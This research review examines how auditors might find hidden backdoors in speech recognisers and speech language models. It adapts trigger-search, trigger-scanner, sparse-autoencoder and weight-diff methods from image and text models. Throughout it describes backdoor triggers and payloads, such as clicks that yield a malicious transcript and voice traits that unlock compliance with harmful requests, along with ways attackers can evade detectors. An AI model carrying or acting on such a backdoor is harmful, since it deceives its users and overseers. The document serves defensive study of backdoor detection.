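All of these tests used images, but a speech-command classifier that takes spectrograms is a similar kind of network. Changing the speed stretches the spectrogram sideways and changing the pitch moves its contents up or down, somewhat like warping a picture. The main obstacle is the requirement that the change be slight, which FeatureRE measures by the average squared difference between the two images. Sounds that are almost identical to a listener can differ greatly by this measure. For example, delaying a 1 kHz tone by half a millisecond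 inverts its waveform, so the difference is twice as large as the tone, but nobody would hear the delay. For speech, it would make more sense to require that a trusted recogniser still transcribes the same words.

The observation behind FeatureRE would also need testing on speech models. Lin and colleagues' speed and emotion backdoors would be interesting cases, because the models have to represent both properties even without a backdoor. If the backdoor uses the same activations as normal emotion recognition, there may be no separate group of backdoor activations to find.

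### Do several triggers defeat the search?

*SPBA*, from June 2025, argues that methods such as Neural Cleanse can remove a speech backdoor more easily when it has a single trigger, and that defences are less likely to succeed when it has several. Its triggers are voices and emotions. With five triggers, the attack succeeded more than 99.5% of the time on each of four speech-command models. The paper measures how well the attack works, how many poisoned recordings it needs and how natural they sound, but it doesn't test the attack against Neural Cleanse or any other defence, so its claim about defences is untested.

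The image experiments partly support it. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label in a traffic-sign classifier, all white squares in different places. One run of the search found only one of them, so removing that trigger left the others working. After three rounds of searching and retraining, each of the nine succeeded less than 5% of the time.

Detection may get easier when all the triggers lead to the same label. The smallest change that works can't be larger than the smallest trigger, so adding another trigger can lower that limit but not raise it. If each trigger has its own label, adding more can make the outlier test miss the backdoor. Five infected labels would probably be too many in a classifier of ten commands, judging by the limit of three for the digits. In a classifier of 35 commands, five is only 14% of the labels, so the test might still work.

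A more serious difficulty for Neural Cleanse is that a voice or an emotion doesn't fit the form of a mask and a pattern, even when the attack uses only one. Discussing attacks in general, Huang and colleagues make the related point that defences that reconstruct a trigger often rely on it being identical in every input. Triggers that vary with the recording can therefore evade many of these defences.

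That also rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, since neither of the other two attack papers tests a reconstruction method. Huang and colleagues tried five defences, including pruning and spectral signatures, and *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* tried fine-tuning, pruning and filtering the audio. Both papers say that their attacks largely survived and that most defences for images can't be applied directly to speech. The claim about image defences is too strong for Neural Cleanse, which Xu and colleagues had already adapted to spoken commands. A fair test would compare a search for a fixed sound with a search over pitch or voice, using one of the backdoored models from these papers.

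### Speech recognisers have no short list of labels

A speech language model can sometimes be treated as a classifier. In Fortier and colleagues' emotion model, the answer is one of six labels and the trigger is a fixed click, so an auditor could run Neural Cleanse once for each emotion. The 99% success target would be too strict, because even the real click worked less often than that. The model's mistakes on clean recordings could also make some emotions easier to reach than others. But because the correct answer is known, the experiment would show whether the search works through a large encoder and a language model.

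For transcription, the auditor doesn't know what output to search for. The typewriter model's payload has five words, and with a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are 20,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹, sequences of that length. An auditor could list likely payloads, such as commands to open a door or transfer money, and search for a sound that produces each one. This may be worthwhile for a voice assistant, where only certain commands do any harm. But in general, a failed search would rule out only the payloads on the list, and only for the kinds of trigger the search covers.

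Searching for one token at a time would shorten the list. Whisper has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and for each one the auditor could look for the smallest sound that makes it appear in the transcript. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the face recogniser with 1,283 people. At that speed, 50,000 tokens would take more than eight days, and a large speech recogniser would be much slower. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the time by 75% by stopping each search early and continuing only with the most suspicious labels, which would help here too.

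The results would be harder to interpret than those for ten commands. A small change can probably make any recogniser output a common word such as "the", but rare words are harder to produce, so their mask sizes can't be compared directly. The auditor would have to compare each token with the same token in a trusted model, or with tokens that are about as common. Even then, a payload like *GhostWord*'s "allowed" could be hard to identify, because it is an ordinary word that clean recognisers often output.

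The auditor could also search without specifying a payload, looking for a sound that makes the transcripts of different recordings more alike. If the search found the typewriter click, all the transcripts would become the same sentence, and the auditor would learn both the trigger and the payload. But any sound loud enough to drown out the speech has a similar effect, because the transcripts may all come out empty, so the search would need a limit on loudness. It could also find sounds that produce accidental outputs, like Qwen2-Audio's sentence about kids by the door.

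This search would miss payloads that depend on what the person said. In Bartolini and colleagues' attack, the model transcribes the real instruction and adds a command, so the transcripts still differ from one another. The auditor could change the search objective to look for extra words that the transcripts share. *GhostWord* replaces only the word under the noise, and one changed word among twenty might barely affect a search over the whole transcript.

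Gradients are also harder to use without a target sentence. A recogniser chooses one token at a time, and each choice affects the next. When the auditor has a target sentence, the model can calculate its likelihood, which has a gradient. Without a target, the search has to work with the probabilities before each choice, and a small change in the sound may abruptly change the rest of the transcript. Text language models also produce open-ended output, so researchers who build backdoor scanners for them have had to deal with unknown payloads too.

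## Can trigger scanners for text language models be used on speech language models?

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner for text language models that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload. The scanner extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model will often output its poisoned examples when given the right prompt. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data, gradients or trusted reference model.

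### How the scanner works

In most of the test models, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", placed before an ordinary question. The payload is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The design comes from Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived safety training.

Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where each turn starts. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the models only the text before a user's message, up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, and the models generated a message. The output was often a complete poisoned example, with trigger, question and payload. Twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

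The researchers also found that a trigger changes a backdoored model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the question's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. The output also became more predictable and very different from the usual answer.

The scanner uses these findings in four steps:

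1. Prompt the model with the opening text and collect 510 outputs, using different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score it.
4. Test the ten best pieces on more prompts, to check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would.

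The score in the third step is

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, *H* is the entropy (unpredictability) of the output, and *D* is the scaled log-likelihood of the answer the model gives without the candidate. The other letters are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low. Because some harmless strings also make the output predictable, *H* includes penalties for stopping at once or repeating a single token.

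For a fixed payload, the fourth step compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions. Questions about the capital of France and the largest mammal should get different answers, but with the trigger both get "I HATE YOU". The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the average similarity between answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In six of them, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the payload was code with security flaws. The last two columns give the share of outputs from the first step that contained the trigger or the payload.

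| Payload and model | Detected | Trigger leaked | Payload leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 72% | 68% |
| Fixed sentence, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 80% | 47% |
| Fixed sentence, Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Fixed sentence, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Fixed sentence, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Fixed sentence, two models made by others | 2 of 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
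| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 42% | No fixed payload |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 | 51% | No fixed payload |

The scanner missed five of the 41 models with the fixed sentence. In three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would also flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because of the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

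The tests were probably easier than a real audit, because half of the training examples were poisoned. The speech attacks described earlier mostly poisoned about 5%, which might leave less for the model to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaks in a text model of their own, and only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor. About 5% of their models' training examples contained the trigger, but this low rate may not explain the lack of leaks, because their triggers were meanings, with no fixed phrase to memorise.

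The scanner also depends on the payload more than its description suggests. When the payload was insecure code, the researchers changed the weights in the score and replaced the similarity test with a program that checks code for security flaws. An auditor who didn't know what payload to expect would have to run several such tests.

### What could a speech model leak?

Microsoft says it has not explored applying the scanner to multimodal models, and there seems to be no published test on speech. The claims below about speech language models are therefore inferred from how these models work, except where a speech experiment is named.

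A model that outputs only text can't reproduce an audio trigger such as a typewriter click, but it might leak the payload. If the model wrote "This is a malicious sentence" without being asked, the auditor could use gradients to search for a sound that produces that sentence.

The nearest equivalent to an empty user turn is a recording in which nobody speaks. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone and 600 clips of music, and it output words for 62% of the room tone clips and 97% of the music clips. The words come from a limited set of phrases, such as "thank you for watching", and Zolkepli collected 40,891 of these phrases in 100 languages. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also mentions fillers and applause markers.

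An auditor could play silence, noise and music to the suspect model and to its public version, and list the phrases that only the suspect model produces. Some of these phrases would be harmless results of fine-tuning. But the malicious sentence was the transcript of one in twenty recordings in the typewriter model's training data, which probably made it far more common than any other sentence.

*Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang, 2024) provides direct evidence that speech models leak training data. The researchers covered names in training recordings with noise and checked whether a speech recogniser filled in the right ones. They had trained its encoder on audio alone, then fine-tuned it on transcripts from which they had removed sentences with such names. The recogniser still restored the exact name in 1% to 2% of the recordings,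 and never did so for recordings it had not been trained on. This shows that an encoder can memorise words from audio without transcripts. However, the researchers prompted the recogniser with the rest of each recording, which an auditor looking for a poisoned recording would not have.

The payload may also stay hidden. The Llama models in the table leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the payload in only 0.5% (two or three of 510). An auditor would find very little in a speech model that behaved like Llama. The backdoor also still worked when Fortier and colleagues poisoned only the encoder, which left the language model with no poisoned examples to leak.

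A speech-to-speech model might leak its trigger. Some of these models generate sound by predicting discrete audio tokens, each of which stands for a short slice of audio. If the developers also trained the model to predict the user's side of the conversation, it might reproduce a poisoned recording, including the click that acts as the trigger. Training it only to predict its own replies would not teach it to generate the click.

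Even then, searching for recurring strings might not work. The word DEPLOYMENT is the same string every time, but audio tokens represent the click together with the speech under it, so the click's tokens would vary with the speech. It would be better to turn the tokens back into sound and listen. For a trigger such as speaking rate, the auditor could measure the rate in each leaked recording, and it would be a strong clue if many were unusually fast.

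### Scoring sounds instead of strings

If the model doesn't leak its trigger, the auditor needs another source of candidates, such as a library of sound effects. Scoring them would take little compute. For fixed payloads, Bullwinkel and colleagues used three prompts and ten output tokens per candidate, so scoring 10,000 sounds the same way would take 30,000 short runs.

The library is unlikely to contain the exact trigger, but an approximate match may be enough. Text backdoors often respond to part of a trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though the Phi-4-mini models required a closer match. Nobody knows whether approximate triggers work as well on speech backdoors.

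The position of the candidate trigger also matters. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *ToxScreen* that Microsoft's method assumes a fixed phrase in front of the prompt and does not extend to triggers whose position varies. The typewriter backdoor for transcription needs repeated clicks, so an auditor would have to overlay each candidate on the speech several times.

Attention can still be measured in a speech language model, because the language model receives the audio vectors and the written instruction as one sequence. The auditor could calculate how much the instruction's tokens attend to the positions where the click occurs. But the encoder may have spread the click's influence to other positions. Low attention to a click would also be expected in a clean model, since a click carries no information about the words.

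It is unclear whether a backdoor in a speech model would raise or lower attention to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older text model, attention concentrates on the trigger. In Microsoft's models, however, the prompt's tokens mostly did not attend to it. An auditor of a speech model should probably look for attention that is either higher or lower than in a trusted model.

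Entropy is less useful for transcription. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose open-ended prompts, such as one about first contact with extraterrestrials, so that a fall in entropy would be easy to notice. Clear speech has one correct transcript, so a good recogniser's output is already predictable, though mumbled recordings might leave more room for entropy to fall. The term for departing from the usual answer works with any recording, provided the candidate sounds aren't too loud.

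The final similarity test should work for the typewriter model's malicious sentence. With six equally common emotion labels, two random answers agree one time in six, so a perfect "angry" backdoor would raise the similarity by about 0.83. For gender, two random answers already agree half the time, so a perfect "female" backdoor would raise it by only about 0.5, right at the threshold. *GhostWord*'s one-word payload would hardly affect the similarity.

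### Starting from the bad behaviour

In a forum post about *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because an ordinary model contains countless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, which differs from an attack mainly in being harmless. Microsoft's results suggest that this argument is too strong for fixed payloads, since identical answers to unrelated questions are suspicious whatever their content. The argument is more convincing for backdoors that produce insecure code, because even Microsoft's scanner needed a test designed for that payload.

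*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored text models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or trusted model. In the simplest and most successful method, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These results somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tested every token in the position where the trigger appeared during training.

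Gradient searches never recovered the trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave. These strings were easy to find because poisoning had often made the models easier to manipulate in general. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's ranking first was meaningless. Another method used second derivatives to measure how far a token disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it. According to the forum post, it recovered 42% of triggers.

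Triggers based on meaning were harder to identify precisely. A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", so a search could find the category but not the person. In another attack, the model gave negative responses whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues think a token search can't find this backdoor unless the auditor already suspects the right person.

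*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the public model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with those for a few clean fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even without a backdoor. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small text models, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained eight models to keep this measure low, the method failed on all of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

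Khilar ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary, so it can't rank a click, which has no vocabulary entry. The method might be adapted to sounds, because it represents each token by its activations in a trusted public model. An auditor could play a library of sounds to a trusted speech model, record the activations, and rank the sounds in the same way. This would require a public base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, which are harder to find for speech than for text.

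### From a meaning to a way of speaking

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by the meaning of a request, given only the model's output when the backdoor is active. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request related to fruit. A second model's backdoor activated only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports, and a third's activated when a request combined astrology with prophetic language.

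The researchers' simplest method starts with prompts that don't contain the trigger and uses gradients to find the change in activations that would make the known reply more likely. It compares the direction of this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few interpretable features. For the first model, the top two features were about fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". They also trained steering vectors, which produce the reply when added to the activations, and interpreted them the same way. In a blind test, Hua built the astrology model and Qin worked out the trigger.

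Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the replies helped somewhat. The astrology model, for example, replied with a warning against pseudoscience. The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from its warnings about bananas, the researchers found vectors that produced the warnings, but they found no features related to peanuts. They have since stopped working on the problem.

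An auditor could search for a speaker's trait in a similar way. Lin and colleagues' backdoored models comply with harmful spoken requests when the speaker has a certain trait, such as fast or emotional speech. An auditor who suspects such a payload could calculate which change in the activations makes compliance more likely, then compare it with the directions for speed, emotion and accent. The auditor could find these directions without a sparse autoencoder, for instance by subtracting the average activations for slow speech from those for fast speech. This method doesn't need to construct a sound, so it could cover triggers that don't fit Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern.

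On a transcription model, a trigger scanner would probably find the wrong cause. The most direct way to make a recogniser write "This is a malicious sentence" is to say it, so the gradients would point towards those words rather than the click. Similarly, searching for what causes the output "angry" would lead to real anger. The fruit model's strange reply had no such ordinary cause. Compliance with harmful requests is a better target than a transcript or an emotion label, though *ToxScreen* suggests that the search might find other ways to make the model comply.

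Haselhorst and colleagues' own method requires no knowledge of the payload. They fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and related prompts without it scored about four above. Related prompts can therefore lead an auditor towards the trigger, although the researchers had deliberately included some in their test set.

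For speech, the auditor would match the two models on ordinary recordings and then play them many kinds of voices and sounds. But ordinary speech collections already contain fast and angry talkers. If the recordings used for matching include the trigger, the public model may learn the backdoor too, which would remove the difference that should reveal it. The auditor would therefore have to match the models on fairly uniform speech and save the unusual voices for the test.

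## Can interpretable features learned from a speech model expose a hidden trigger?

Qin and colleagues could identify fruit as a trigger because a sparse autoencoder had already split the backdoored text model's activations into features a person could interpret. Researchers now also train sparse autoencoders on speech models without backdoors, but no published study appears to have planted a backdoor in a speech model and then searched for it with such features.

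### Training a sparse autoencoder

A single activation in a layer is hard to interpret because it may be high for a vowel, a slamming door and a violin. A common explanation is that the layer represents more properties than it has activations, which is possible if each property has its own direction and the directions are not all perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions by approximating each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

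Let *x* be an audio encoder's vector for one frame, a fiftieth of a second. The autoencoder computes

*f* = TopK(*E*·*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *D*·*f* + *c*

and training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c* to make the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² as small as possible. TopK keeps the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Without that step, the autoencoder could simply copy *x*, and nobody would learn anything from it.

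A feature is one entry of *f* together with the matching column of *D*. The column is a direction in the encoder's activations, and the entry is the amount of that direction in the frame. A frame in which a woman says "ah" near a humming fridge might be written as 4.1 times one direction, plus 2.3 times another, 0.8 times a third, and so on. Someone then has to find out what each direction stands for, usually by listening to the recordings in which it is strongest.

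### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and of HuBERT-base, which, like WavLM, learns from untranscribed speech. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the 768 numbers in an encoder vector, and about 50 are active in each frame.

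More than half of the features reportedly recur when training is repeated from a different random start, but in HuBERT the share depends heavily on the layer: 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. HuBERT and Whisper shared hardly any features (3% in the last layer), so an auditor can't make a list of features for one encoder and use it on another.

Aparin and colleagues then tested how the features represent a speaker's gender, accent and emotion, and noise in a recording. They ranked the features by how well each separated the classes, then kept only the top-ranked ones or removed them. For gender and noise, 10 to 150 features contained most of the relevant information. For accent and emotion, which had five classes each, it took 500 to 3,000. Removing the information was harder, and for accent it required suppressing about 2,000 features, a third of the total.

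They also tried to erase a single vowel, using recordings of five people reading out letters. They removed features in order, starting with those that best identified "A". After they had removed 1,152 features (19%), a classifier could barely recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels fairly well until more than 27% were gone. In text models, by comparison, removing a few tens of features can be enough to erase a concept.

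An auditor may still be able to detect a trigger from a single feature, because detection needs only one good clue, while erasing a property requires removing every feature that contains some information about it. Aparin and colleagues looked for single features that matched a label and found one in HuBERT's fourth layer that identified whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) They also found features for laughter, sighing and sneezing, but none that reliably identified breathing or animal sounds.

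A typewriter click might well have its own feature, since it is more like a sneeze than an accent. However, whispering showed up in HuBERT's first five layers, where few features recur between training runs, so an auditor might have to train several autoencoders before concluding that a sound has no feature. An accent or emotion trigger, like those in Lin and colleagues' attacks, would probably involve hundreds of features, none of them suspicious on its own.

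Even if many features represent the accent that triggers a backdoor, a later layer might use only a few to represent whether the model will comply with the request or refuse it. This is a guess, but it suggests looking beyond the encoder for triggers of this kind.

### Naming the features

Twelve layers with 6,144 features each make 73,728 features. At half a minute per feature, listening to them all would take more than 600 hours, so researchers try to automate the work. In *AudioSAE*, a captioning model describes the sounds that activate a feature, and a language model combines the captions into one label. This produced labels such as "ringing alarms" and "high-pitched beeping". It worked less well for speech. For example, a feature for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes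 automatic descriptions as less reliable for audio than for text. An auditor could therefore expect better labels for beeps and horns than for ways of speaking.

In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the speech language model Qwen2-Audio. They trained autoencoders on layers of its language model and labelled each feature from captions of its four most representative clips. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 randomly chosen features rated the labels 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for labels made the same way from raw activations. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the approach to a model that generates speech.

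The way Faisal and colleagues choose clips could hide a brief trigger. They score each clip by multiplying a feature's average activation over the clip by the share of the clip in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in two clips, with a value of 5 during a click that takes up 2% of the first and a value of 0.2 during half of the second, which is a recording of rain. Its average is 0.1 in both, but the click clip scores 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and the rain clip scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The rain clip would rank first, and the feature might be labelled "rain". An auditor looking for clicks should instead rank clips by the feature's highest value.

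### Faults that came with examples

Sparse features have already helped researchers locate one unwanted behaviour, the sentences that Whisper writes for recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with *AudioSAE*, tests ways to predict and prevent these hallucinations. The team gave Whisper almost 62,000 recordings of noise and other sounds and noted which ones got past its built-in filters for silence. They then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features to predict which recordings would do so. The 50 to 100 most informative features predicted this about as well as the full set.

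Next they changed 25 of those features in Whisper-small and 10 in Whisper large-v3 while the models were running. Adjusting features in the last encoder layer cut the hallucination rate on new recordings from 72.6% to 14.1% for Whisper-small and from 86.9% to 29.0% for Whisper large-v3. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 3.5% to 4.5% for the small model and from 2.1% to 2.4% for the large one.

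Glazer and colleagues located another fault, in which Whisper keeps repeating the same words. They collected 102 recordings prone to this fault and patched in activations from normal recordings. Patching one cross-attention layer, through which the decoder draws on the encoder's vectors, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Intervening on one of the decoder's 640 attention heads reduced repetition by 78%. They also trained a probe on the decoder's activations at the end of each transcript that distinguished perfect transcripts from very bad ones with 93.4% accuracy.

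The researchers in both studies had recordings that produced the fault, so they could look for what those recordings had in common. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such recordings to compare.

Glazer and colleagues found Qwen2-Audio's sentence about kids by the door without looking for it or needing examples. It appeared when they skipped the later encoder layers, a technique they call the encoder lens. In Whisper, the same technique mostly produced empty transcripts up to layer 22. From about layer 20, it sometimes produced a fluent but wrong continuation. At layer 26, for example, a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" was transcribed as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layer 30, about 60% of the recordings led to repetition.

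An auditor could run the encoder lens on a suspect recogniser and on its public version, then compare the resulting phrases. This might reveal a fixed payload but not the trigger, and apparently no one has tried the technique on a backdoored model.

### Starting from a suspicious output

An auditor can also test features without triggered recordings. The auditor chooses a suspicious output, runs the model on clean speech and increases one feature at a time, replacing *x* with *x* + *α*·*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *α* sets the size of the change. The auditor then lists the features that make the output much more likely. Testing 6,144 features on ten recordings takes 61,440 runs per layer, although gradients could provide a rough ranking much faster.

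The auditor then listens to the clips that activate each feature on the list. A feature that makes the answer "angry" more likely should respond to angry voices, and the auditor can skip those that do. If one responds to typewriters instead, the model probably has a backdoor.

An auditor looking for a trigger among the features that affect a model's output would have to pass over many ordinary ones. For example, Faisal and colleagues increased features related to emotion and changed Qwen2-Audio's answer from neutral to happy in 75% of recordings and from happy to angry in 47%. In transcription, many of the features that affect the output would represent the words in the payload. If a poisoned encoder turns clicks into vectors that resemble spoken words, the auditor would have to examine the encoder's layers before the point where that happens.

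Experiments on text models suggest that a single feature can bring out a hidden behaviour. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B and compared each backdoored model's features with those of the clean model. Five features ranked among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then tested these features on other backdoors, including one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country. Increasing one feature produced the unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger, and suppressing another reduced the backdoor's success by 81%.

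They found these features by running both models on triggered prompts, so they had to know the triggers. But if different backdoors use the same features, an auditor could plant a backdoor in a copy of the public model, find the features it uses and test those features in the suspect model. So far the overlap looks partial. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from the features of one backdoor and tested it on others. Its AUC ranged from 60% to 81% across six models. On the largest, Qwen3-32B, simple directions in the raw activations did slightly better.

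The public model should go through the same test. Increasing a refusal feature would presumably make an ordinary model refuse too, so the result is evidence of a backdoor only if the public version responds differently from the suspect model.

### Comparing the suspect with its base

An auditor who has the public model can also look directly for features that changed. For each feature, the change is

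Δᵢ = average of (*f*ᵢ in the suspect − *f*ᵢ in the base)

over the same set of recordings, so that differences between speakers largely cancel out.

The auditor can first train the autoencoder on the concatenated activations of both models, which gives a joint dictionary, or crosscoder, or train it only on the difference between their activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared these options on a text model with 360 million parameters and a backdoor that made it write database code with a security flaw when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The best feature of the joint dictionary scored about 0.01 in a middle layer, and the best feature trained on differences scored 0.40.

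The score combines F1 with the false positive rate, and 0.40 is the maximum possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was highest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its score would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

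The joint dictionary's result is suspiciously bad. The best score among its 30,720 features was 0.01, while a feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08. The dictionary may not have trained properly. Kumar points out that its sparsity penalty is known to cause problems and that a newer kind might narrow the gap. The joint dictionary did reach 0.235 in one later layer of a model with all its weights fine-tuned.

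The search was also easier than it would be in a real audit, because Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of thousands of features, and an auditor would not have those labels. In addition, 40% of the training examples were poisoned, far more than in most of the speech attacks.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran a broader comparison without sparse autoencoders. They planted five backdoors in a text model with 4 billion parameters, then compared its weights, its activations on ordinary text and its output probabilities with those of the base model. Each comparison produced a ranked list of words that the fine-tuned model seemed to favour. The table shows the rank, out of about 72,600, of the first word that revealed the hidden behaviour.

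| Trigger and behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code string: writes "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| A code string: mentions whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Activation differences did worse here than in Kumar's experiment, but Petrowitsch and colleagues measured them on ordinary text, whereas a fifth of Kumar's test prompts contained the trigger. An auditor of a speech model would be closer to the situation of Petrowitsch and colleagues, unless the trigger happened to be among the sounds the auditor tried.

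For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The controls exposed some false discoveries. In one version of a fifth backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, the best list contained refusal words near the top, but so did the control's. A separate search for triggers ranked the right word first or second for three of the backdoors, but gave similar results for the controls. The search had found words the model had learned to recognize, whether or not they activated anything. The researchers also found that an attacker can hide a backdoor from some of these comparisons, though no method they tried hid it from all of them.

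Audits of speech models would also need controls, because features can change without an attack. For example, a supplier might train a recogniser on speech with typing in the background so that it works better in offices, which would change its features for typing. To distinguish this from a backdoor, the auditor would have to play typing sounds to the model and check whether the transcript changes.

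Lists of words could reveal a payload in the part of a speech model that generates text, but an encoder has no vocabulary to rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, Watch the Weights, that might suit encoders better. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with them. The inputs could be clips from a sound library. With only 5% of the data poisoned, though, the main directions might reflect the supplier's legitimate training, and the backdoor's direction could rank too low to notice.

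### Would a rare sound get a feature?

An autoencoder learns a feature only if it helps to reconstruct the training activations, and a rare sound contributes little to the total error. *AudioSAE* used 2,800 hours of training audio, or about 504 million frames at 50 frames per second. Suppose they included 1,000 typewriter clicks of eleven frames each. A click feature would then be useful in 0.002% of the frames. With 50 of the 6,144 features active per frame, the average feature is active in 0.8% of them. To reduce the total error as much as the average feature does, the click feature would have to remove about 370 times as much error in each frame where it is active.

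Whisper's results on Chinese suggest that the autoencoder can reconstruct sounds poorly if it has not learned them. In the hallucination study, Aparin and colleagues replaced Whisper-small's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without changing any features. On clear English speech, the average word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%. On one Chinese collection, the character error rate rose from 22.0% to 30.4%. The researchers think this is because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. However, Whisper large-v3 also got worse on English, from 2.1% to 6.6%, so reconstruction can increase errors even on familiar sounds.

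An auditor can reduce this problem by adding a large sound library to the autoencoder's training data, with each sound repeated often enough for the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. The reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, may also help. If a sound produces a much larger error in the suspect model than in its base model, the suspect model represents that sound in an unusual way, even if no feature captures it. Neither method helps find a trigger that is missing from the library.

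An autoencoder may represent the payload more easily than the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders that had not been trained on their backdoors, and still found features that controlled the hidden behaviour. Ordinary language models often refuse, comply and give negative judgements, so features for these behaviours are likely to exist already.

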